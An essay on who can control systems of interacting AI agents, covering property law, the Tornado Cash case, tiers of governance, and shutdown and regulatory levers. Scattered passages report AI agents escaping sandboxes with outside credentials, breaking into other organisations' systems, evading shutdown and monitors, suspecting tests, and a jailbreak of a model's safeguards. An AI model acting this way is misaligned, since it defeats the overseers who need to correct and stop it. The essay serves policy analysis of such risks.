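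The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys rivals to the view that property is a bundle of rights. These theories treat one feature as the essence of property, such as the right to exclude others or the right to use the thing. The choice of theory can decide a case, as it did when an American court considered whether anyone could own software that nobody could change.

### Authority without ownership

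A health inspector can close a restaurant without owning any part of it. The law article *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* gives a way to describe this by combining Honoré's list with the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who sorted legal relations into pairs. If one person has a right, someone else has a duty. If one person has a power, meaning the ability to change another's legal position, the other has a liability to have it changed. An owner has a mixture of rights, duties, powers and liabilities. A regulator has only certain powers, so the inspector can close the restaurant but cannot sell it or keep its takings.

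These powers do not have to conflict with ownership. Honoré lists the ban on harmful use as part of what it means to own something, so a regulator that enforces the ban takes away nothing the owner was entitled to.

The lack of a single owner for all the services limits what a company may do much more than what a government may do, because a government's authority depends on its territory and the wording of its laws. In the Tornado Cash case, the US government had ample jurisdiction over the people involved but lost because of how the law was worded.

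### Software that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer. Users pay coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which makes the money hard to trace. Smart contracts do the mixing. These are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Because North Korean hackers had used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put it on its sanctions list in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use.

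Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury Department. Tornado Cash included some contracts that its operators could change and others that nobody could, and the lawsuit concerned only the unchangeable ones (Morgan Lewis, 2024). OFAC had relied on a law that lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest. The users lost in the first court but won on appeal on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel that the unchangeable contracts were not property.

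The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners must be able to exclude others. According to a passage of the opinion reproduced by the writer Molly White, excluding others had become impossible because more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a "trusted setup ceremony" that permanently removed anyone's ability to update, delete or otherwise control the code. The judges added that the sanctions did not stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

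Schneider infers a lack of control from divided ownership. The judges instead concluded that the contracts had no owner because no one controlled them. The government lost its authority over the contracts only because this law is about property, and Congress could pass another that covers software without an owner.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. By then governments were also pursuing the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court had sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April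 2027* (2026) reports that prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges, while Storm has asked the judge to acquit him.

Roman Storm was convicted of providing a service that moved more than $1 billion in criminal money, according to *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. His conviction did not depend on his owning the Tornado Cash contracts. The government could punish the people who ran the service, but it could not shut down the contracts by convicting them.

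It could also make the contracts less useful. After the 2022 listing, Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze coins held at the listed addresses, and the code-sharing site GitHub took the project's code offline for several weeks. In the previous section's terms, the government and these companies could limit Tornado Cash but not stop it.

How much of this applies to AI depends on how common such ownerless parts are. The law firm BCLP thinks the ruling would probably not protect the many blockchain projects whose operators keep some control. Almost every AI service has such an operator, because it runs on hardware that somebody owns and pays for. An open-weight model resembles the Tornado Cash contracts in that its developer cannot recall it, but whoever runs a copy can turn that copy off. The difficulty with a hybrid megasystem is that it has too many owners, rather than none.

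The ruling gives software developers an awkward incentive to avoid the law by giving up control of their contracts. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who make their contracts upgradeable may bring them back within OFAC's reach. Developers of AI agents could have the same incentive if legislators tie every duty to the power to change the agent.

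### Where a megasystem begins and ends

Under the judges' test, a hybrid megasystem as a whole is not property, because nobody can exclude everyone else from it, even though each of its parts is property. City traffic is similar, since nobody owns it even though every car has an owner.

Another obstacle is that it is hard to tell where a network begins and ends. Schneider calls this the network identification problem and later renames it the "system demarcation problem". She adds that people who are "wired in" may not know how many such systems they belong to.

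She claims only that finding the boundaries will be difficult, because some parts are hidden and networks overlap. These are separate problems. If parts are hidden, an investigator with better records or a court order could find more of the boundary. But where networks overlap, there may be no single boundary to find. The card network's fraud-detection model takes part in the medicine trade, but also in the sale of shoes and train tickets, and no amount of evidence would show that it belongs to just one of these systems.

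Vague boundaries seldom prevent ownership. No one can say exactly where a mountain stops, yet people own mountains, because surveyors draw lines across the slopes and the law treats the lines as real. A completely undefined thing would still make poor property, since owners and their neighbours need to know what is off limits. A megasystem would be harder to survey than a mountain, because agents connect to new tools as they work.

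Nobody is actually trying to buy a hybrid megasystem. The boundary matters because an authority has to know which services its orders cover, and it can draw that boundary to suit its purpose. Competition regulators do this when they define a "market". They imagine that one firm is the only seller of a product and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If too many buyers would switch to alternatives, the regulators add those to the market and repeat the test. For the allergy medicine, the market might end up being all similar tablets sold online in one country. The regulators could then limit prices in that market without knowing how far the megasystem extends.

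This works less well for finding causes. The payment service sells no tablets, so it would fall outside the market, and an investigator who looked only at the sellers would miss that its refusals helped keep the cheaper supplier out. The network identification problem is therefore a stronger argument against anyone's ability to explain or repair a megasystem than against their ability to set limits on it.

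### One owner, shared rules or neither

When nobody owns the whole system, a private organisation can get authority over other people's agents only by agreement. The Gradient Institute based its August 2026 framework for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources on this principle. The framework sorts systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents. An organisation loses **unilateral reach** as it moves up the tiers, meaning the part of the system it can see and change without anyone else's consent.

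| Tier | Who governs | What one organisation can reach alone | Failures that appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | The whole system | Misunderstood handovers, spreading errors, agreement on a wrong answer |
| Federated | Each organisation governs its own agents under shared rules | Its own agents; whoever runs the shared platform can also act on what passes through it | Collusion, deceptive bargaining, overuse of shared resources |
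| Open | No central authority | Its own agents, and the choice of whom they deal with | Fake identities, infected shared tools, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown |

The failures in each tier also occur in the tiers below it in the table. Even in the singular tier, full reach does not guarantee control. For example, an organisation may shut down a supervising agent without noticing that the agents that one started are still running. Agents can also make more decisions than human reviewers can check, so the reviewers begin to approve them by reflex.

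The singular tier can include agents that depend on more than one company. If a company rents its model from a developer, the Gradient Institute counts the two as jointly deploying one agent. This is reasonable for most purposes, but it hides how rights over the agent are divided, since the company cannot stop the developer from changing the model. A company can also leave the tier without meaning to, because once a customer sends an agent to its help desk, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern.

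In the **federated tier**, the participants may write the rules together, or a platform may set them. The Gradient Institute compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine, and no one has to own the whole route, because both countries work within a common framework.

Without unilateral control, however, an owner cannot always undo its own mistakes. In one of the framework's invented examples, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can fix its own software, but it cannot cancel the contract on its own. It has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, unless the rules already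 provide a cooling-off period.

Collusion causes a different problem because the organisations that deploy the agents usually profit from it, so they have a good reason not to correct their own agents even though they have the authority to. The researchers therefore want the shared rules to make monitoring compulsory. They also want the platform to watch for prices that rise together and suspend the agents involved.

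The **open tier** comes closest to Schneider's hybrid megasystem. Agents meet strangers there and have no common rulebook. An organisation still has several options:

- It can stay out. The researchers stress that a company enters this tier by deciding to deploy there.
- It can send in only a narrow agent, with few tools, a fixed task and no power to do serious damage.
- It can send in a more general agent that deals mainly with others that follow the same voluntary standards, a form of polycentric governance (rule-making by several independent authorities).
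- In every case it can treat strangers as untrustworthy, cap its agent's spending and rate of action, and withdraw the agent if something looks wrong.

All of these protect the organisation or limit the harm its own agent does, but none gives it authority over anyone else's agent. The organisation can't inspect strangers' software or make them identify themselves. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Even a careful organisation can't avoid every shared weakness. If an attacker alters a popular tool on a public server, the tool may pass malicious instructions to agents at dozens of companies that have never dealt with one another. The server's operator can withdraw the tool, but according to the Gradient Institute, no single operator could halt a failure that had spread across several platforms,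 and it is unclear whether the law would protect one that tried.

This substantially supports Schneider. The researchers say that control of most failures in the open tier lies beyond any single organisation. But some of those failures are still predictions. For example, agents have not yet taken over the registries and reputation systems they rely on at any scale. The framework is also written for organisations that deploy agents, and it doesn't cover questions of law and regulation. Its phrase "no central governing authority" means that nobody runs the environment, but the companies and servers involved are still subject to the laws of the countries they are in.

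The medicine example belongs to the federated tier as long as all trade passes through the marketplace. The marketplace sets the terms, and it can hide an offer or suspend a seller without owning either side's agent. If the selling agent starts to deal directly with the buying agent over the internet, with no terms agreed in advance, that pair moves into the open tier. The marketplace then has no authority over their deals, although what it owns has not changed.

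### Many hands

Divided ownership also makes it hard to say who should answer for the result. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He observed that because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome.

With AI agents, sometimes the only problem is that nobody can trace what happened, because each company keeps its own records and an investigator cannot combine them. The Gradient Institute recommends a shared way to identify agents, a common log that reveals tampering, and a digital signature from each company on the record of its own agents' actions. A company could not later deny having vouched for a record it had signed, though the signature would not prove that the record was true.

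Even with complete records, there may be nobody to blame. Suppose a regulator obtains the logs of all four systems in the medicine example. It finds a small price experiment, a larger order, a few declined payments and a ranking that favoured reliable sellers. Each step was reasonable when the system took it. Without any one of them, the price might not have reached $15, so each owner can blame the other three. The Gradient Institute describes such harms as having "no decisive contributor" from whom the victims could seek compensation.

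It also recommends that every agent have an identifiable person or organisation responsible for it. That would help with the first problem, but in the medicine example each of the four agents already has an answerable owner, and still no one answers for the price.

When many parties may be responsible for a harm, courts have sometimes divided the damages among them. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California ruled on a claim by a woman who had developed a tumour after her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. She could not tell which of many manufacturers had made the pills, so the court allowed her to claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This remedy for untraceable harm fits the medicine example badly, because in the DES case the court could assume that one of the companies had made the pills that did the damage.

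Assigning the duty before anything goes wrong would work better. A law, or the marketplace's own terms, could require the marketplace to investigate any medicine whose price rises by more than 20% in a month. The marketplace did no more than the others to cause the rise, but it can see every offer and hide any of them. But to stay out of trouble, the marketplace might block increases that reflected a real shortage, and some suppliers would leave for sites with no such rule.

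Holding owners to account can change how they use the authority they already have, although it isn't the same as controlling the system. A fine in December doesn't help a patient who overpaid in June, but the supplier might have cut its price if it had expected to have to explain the rise.

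## What developers and hosting companies can still do

The supplier might cut its price to avoid having to explain it later, but some other companies could act without waiting for it. One is the US developer whose model runs the retailer's buying agent. Every request to a closed model passes through servers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can refuse a customer, limit what the model does, change it or withdraw it. Each of these is a **lever**, an action by which a named party can stop, limit or redirect part of a system. Cloud hosts, tool registries and payment networks have levers too. Anyone who doubts Schneider's conclusion can point out that agents depend on such companies, which often use their levers.

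### What a developer can do to its own model

In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, so it can keep checking customers after giving them access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June. OpenAI restricts its strongest cybersecurity models similarly, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

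Fable's users face different limits. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger, block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, and an older model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. A developer can therefore tighten or loosen its limits without switching anything off.

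On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. The company disagreed with the order but complied. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm. For him at least, the withdrawal took less than five hours, although Anthropic had released the model to hundreds of millions of people.

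Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable returned on 1 July. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

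The episode is strong evidence that a developer can stop its own closed model and then change how it behaves for everybody. But withdrawing one model may achieve little. Anthropic's other models kept running during the nearly three weeks when the public could not use Fable, and the error message that Willison received recommended one of them. Every other model that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone who wanted that code could get it elsewhere.

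Withdrawals are usually much slower. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model and requests to it start to fail. Customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, received notice on 30 September 2026 and lost the model on 30 November. The delay protects people who have built services on a model. Before an earlier retirement, the automation platform Make warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still relying on the old models would stop working.

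Even so, users may object when a company withdraws a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The company retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, OpenAI (2026) said. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began to build their own versions. OpenAI also kept the model available for the time being to developers who connected their own software to it, so the retirement would not have stopped an agent that used GPT-4o in this way.

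### Stopping one agent

Switching off a model to stop a single agent also cuts off everyone else who uses that model. To block only the agent, a company has to know which requests come from it. Anthropic's trouble distinguishing users by nationality in June shows what happens when a company can't tell its users apart.

The specialists interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, and permission to do only its task. If the agent misbehaves, the company can revoke that permission without affecting its other agents. It can also route the agent's requests through a gateway, which checks for warning signs such as a sudden rise in requests or an unusually large transfer of data. Another option is to issue credentials that expire, so that a forgotten agent loses its access automatically.

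These methods target what an agent needs, so a company can also use them against agents it doesn't own. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" based on the same idea, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A website can block someone else's agent within seconds of recognising it, but it can't control what the agent then does on other sites.

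Tool registries, the public catalogues from which agents get their tools, have less control. A registry can remove a dangerous tool in minutes, which prevents new downloads, but copies already installed keep working. If the tool runs on its maker's server, the maker can switch it off for all users at once.

A payment network can act fastest, because it decides on each payment within seconds. It can stop an agent from buying or selling by card, but the agent can still send messages, write software or pay in some other way. Blocking card payments would also have little effect on most of what agents now do, since most of the tool downloads that Stein counted were for computing work.

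### When a company shuts off its own agents

A company has to notice that something is wrong before it can stop its own agents. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. The attacks were designed for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves overseers with less to check.

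The company then has to find every agent involved, including any that other agents started. It also has to know who may order the shutdown. IT Brew asks whether that decision belongs to the vendor or the customer when the vendor has built an agent into the customer's software. A wrong decision can be expensive, because a shutdown may interrupt critical services.

An agent might also evade the shutdown, as OpenAI's models evaded the limits of their test environment in July. Newer models appear less likely to break such limits. Anthropic gave several of its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, which is still more than 50 tasks. Mythos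 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models did that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict.

Jason Rebholz, whose company sells software for keeping track of agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Schneider would presumably agree. Rebholz instead advises each company to control its own agents and keep outside agents from abusing its systems. If most companies did this, they could limit a good deal of harm even though none could stop the whole megasystem.

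### How few companies hold the main levers

The AI industry has hubs like the one in the earlier network example, which could stop four agents by itself, but no single company is the hub for everything.

The report *2026* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, estimates how much businesses pay for API access, which lets their own software use a model. Anthropic received 55% of this spending in 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, for a combined 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. The survey covered nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, so the shares elsewhere may be quite different.

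Shares of spending also exaggerate how much of the work these companies' models do, because their models cost more. In July 2026 Anthropic took 65% of the spending on one service that connects customers to many models, but only 30% of the volume. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, came second by volume, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*.

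Many companies also build their agents on a platform that coordinates the agents' work, which gives the platform's owner another way to control them. Of 162 companies that named their main platform in August, 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). An agent may run on one company's platform and use another company's model, and either company could then interrupt it.

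An interruption may not last, however, because the agent's owner may have a second supplier. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses in a sample paid for AI, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to figures in Big Technology. At least 28.5% of the businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, must therefore have paid both. In its *First Take*, the consultancy Gartner tells companies to design their systems so that work continues if a vendor has to go offline. This is sensible for a hospital or a bank, but the same design would keep a harmful agent running after one developer cut it off, as long as the next developer didn't recognise the problem.

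Most of the chips also belong to a small group of companies. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. If a developer refused to stop its own model, these hosts could in principle cut off its compute.

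Cutting off a developer is a powerful step for a host, but it also cuts off everyone who uses that developer's models for something harmless, and the developer may have machines with another host. Hosts can also keep a model available after its developer has retired it. Anthropic sets the retirement dates on most platforms that offer its models, but Amazon Bedrock and Google's service set their own, which may be later.

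Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. That leaves ample capacity to run other developers' models, including open-weight ones.

### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in US businesses' use of AI in 2026, up from 11% in 2025, but received only 4% of the spending. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives the average prices behind these figures as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of the spending. Chinese models took 89% of the spending on open models. Kimi alone took 61%, while Llama, the most popular American one, took 7%.

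Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, has a larger share of the open-model market than Anthropic has of the whole market, but it has much less control. It can stop offering the model on its own servers or keep its next model closed, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Open models may also be more common than these spending estimates suggest, because the estimates may miss private copies that nobody pays for.

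Other companies may still be able to stop a copy. If its user rents the hardware, the cloud host can shut off the machine. If the user owns the hardware, no cloud host can do that, but the agent may still need a website operator's permission, someone else's tool or a payment service. An agent that writes malicious software on a private computer needs none of these until it tries to put the software on someone else's machine.

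### The medicine, party by party

In the medicine example, several companies could each interrupt the trade without anyone else's consent. The times in the table are rough estimates and don't include the time a company takes to decide to act.

| Party | What it could halt alone | How fast | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer | The buying agent's use of its model | Minutes to hours | The selling agent, and the buying agent if the retailer switches models |
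| Developer's cloud host | Everything the developer runs on the host's machines | Minutes to hours | The selling agent, and the developer's services on other hosts |
| Chinese developer | Nothing in the present trade | Never | All four systems |
| Retailer | Its buying agent | Minutes | The selling agent's trade with other buyers |
| Supplier | Its selling agent | Minutes | Trade between other buyers and sellers |
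| Marketplace | Sales on its site, by one supplier or by all | Minutes | Direct deals and sales on other sites |
| Card network | Card payments to the supplier | Seconds | The agents' negotiations, and sales paid for in other ways |

The US developer could break the loop by cutting off the buying agent, but the retailer might then run out of the medicine, and the supplier could keep charging everyone else $15. The developer also has little reason to step in, because it sees only the retailer's side of the trade, where each order looks ordinary.

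The retailer could keep its agent running but limit the size of each order, which would end its part in the spiral and still keep some stock on the shelves. The marketplace could suspend the supplier and leave the second supplier's offer in place, provided the payment service approved the sales.

If the buying and selling agents dealt with each other directly and paid by bank transfer, only their owners, the US developer, its host and the bank could interrupt them. If the retailer also ran an open-weight model on its own machines, only the owners and the bank could do so.

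The least disruptive remedy in the original example is for the card network to check the second supplier and start approving its legitimate payments, which wouldn't require stopping anything. The matching agent would then send that supplier more buyers, and the first supplier would have a cheaper competitor again. The card network could do this alone, but its records contain only a few declined payments to a new seller, with nothing to connect them to the price of another company's medicine.

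## What governments can still do

A competition regulator could make that connection. If the card network, the marketplace, the retailer and the supplier all come under its jurisdiction, it can order each to hand over its records and then compare them. Governments can also ban a company from offering a model, decide who may buy the chips that models run on, and cut the power to machines in their territory. These powers are weaker abroad, but a government can still set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell in its country.

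### Orders to companies

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions of this kind. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers companies that offer AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about eleven days' sales, so for a rich company losing the European market is probably the greater threat.

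The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. In Anthropic's case, a testing partner had mistakenly given Claude access to the real internet, and it entered the systems of three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. The Commission received the answers on 24 November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure. Regulators take far longer to establish what went wrong than a developer needs to withdraw a model, which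 can be done in hours.

The Commission's authority over these incidents is also disputed, because the AI Act exempts some research and development done before a model goes on sale. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

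In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that the company thought the inquiry might force it to change how it designs its models. An agency can therefore pressure a developer without an AI-specific law. But consumer protection law is better suited to cases where a company misleads its customers than to harms that several companies' agents cause together.

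### Duties that follow one product

The AI Act divides duties among the company that provides a model, the one that builds an AI system on it, and the "deployer" that uses the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that this works poorly for agents. The model's provider usually has the most expertise, but cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone gives the model particular tools and uses it in a particular setting. The deployer knows the setting but depends on the provider for information about the model. The researchers conclude that requiring companies to pass on information does not solve the problem of responsibility being split among many of them.

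Their criticism concerns the companies behind a single agent. A hybrid megasystem adds another gap, because the retailer's agent and the supplier's agent belong to separate supply chains. Duties to share information along each chain do not require the retailer and the supplier to share information with each other.

The Act does require high-risk systems to withstand errors that arise when they interact with other systems. Providers that follow a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models are also expected to consider whether a model might collude with other AI systems. In the medicine example, the US developer could test for collusion before releasing its model.

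However, most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as some of those used in education and the courts. The Act does not list setting the price of an allergy medicine as a high-risk use. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For now, the Act gives the Commission far more power over the developer of the buying agent's model than over the retailer that told the agent never to run out of stock.

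### Control over chips

Governments can also act on hardware, which is harder to copy or hide than software. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is a good point of control:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity.
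- It is excludable, meaning that a seller or a state can keep a physical chip from somebody, whereas anyone can copy a file.
- It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and work out how many calculations they can do per second.
- Few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

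Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages shrink as chips and training methods improve, because a developer then needs less hardware to reach the same ability. They also warn that a government could abuse its control over compute.

This argument applies better to training a model than to running one. The supplier in the medicine example may need only one server to run its selling agent, and no inspector would notice one server. Thousands of agents working at once need much more hardware, so a government has a better chance of finding a large operation than a small one.

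The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to some data centres in other countries, as Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Certain shipments now need a licence if the data centre supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence to start using its existing chips to serve such a company. The House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for using controlled hardware over the internet.

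Congress may go further. As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may restrict chip exports before its new members take their seats in January (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

A licence has little effect if the buyer passes the chips on. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China.

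Location checks could make this easier to detect. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, because the answer requires a secret key stored inside it. The server then measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away. Beijing is about 4,500 km away, so a chip there would take at least about 30 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. By December 2025, Nvidia had developed optional software for checking locations. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that May, proposed to make such checks compulsory for controlled chips. A check can reveal that a chip has moved, but somebody still has to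 recover or disable it.

Export controls may partly explain why Chinese companies own so little of the world's AI compute. But they have not kept Chinese models out of American businesses, which spend more on Chinese open-weight models than on any other open-weight models. Restricting chips can slow a rival's progress, but it does not remove models the rival has already released.

The US government is better placed to control hardware already running, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Congress could let it order those companies to cut off a customer, including on machines abroad, although the host countries might object.

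### Orders to shut down a model

The June directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the US government can take a model offline, though its authority to do so was less certain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relied on export law, and that the Commerce Department had never treated access to a model as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to set the directive aside.

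Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, calls the export directive a "blunt trade instrument" and objects that the government had no option between doing nothing and causing a worldwide shutdown. On 23 July 2026, he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a power designed for such emergencies.

Under the bill, officials would depend on developers to restrict or shut down their own models. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would have to be able to stop a model from taking new requests, cut off users, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities and shut it down completely. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, provided the order was proportionate to the danger. Federal officials could inspect the company to check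 that it had complied. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

Incidents that could lead to an order include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring systems, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The bill would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and that earn the company at least $500 million a year.

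Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that only just earns $500 million a year from its system. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it is about 15% of a day's revenue, so the largest developers could afford to resist for a while.

Critics have found several gaps in the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing, so the new power apparently would not apply to an event like the one at Hugging Face that prompted the bill. Rep. Ted Lieu has conceded that the bill does not cover open-weight models, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Another objection, in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), is that the government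 would still depend on private companies to cooperate. That dependence is real, but Anthropic obeyed the June directive despite disagreeing with it, and the bill would add fines and inspections.

The bill also depends on whether a particular AI system caused an incident, which is a problem for hybrid megasystems. If several systems caused the harm together, as in the medicine example, Homeland Security would find it hard to decide whose model to restrict, even if the damage were large.

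On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the year's session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A Senate bill has also stalled. The Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would let the developer decide whether to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass it on 16 September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that a broad requirement might affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

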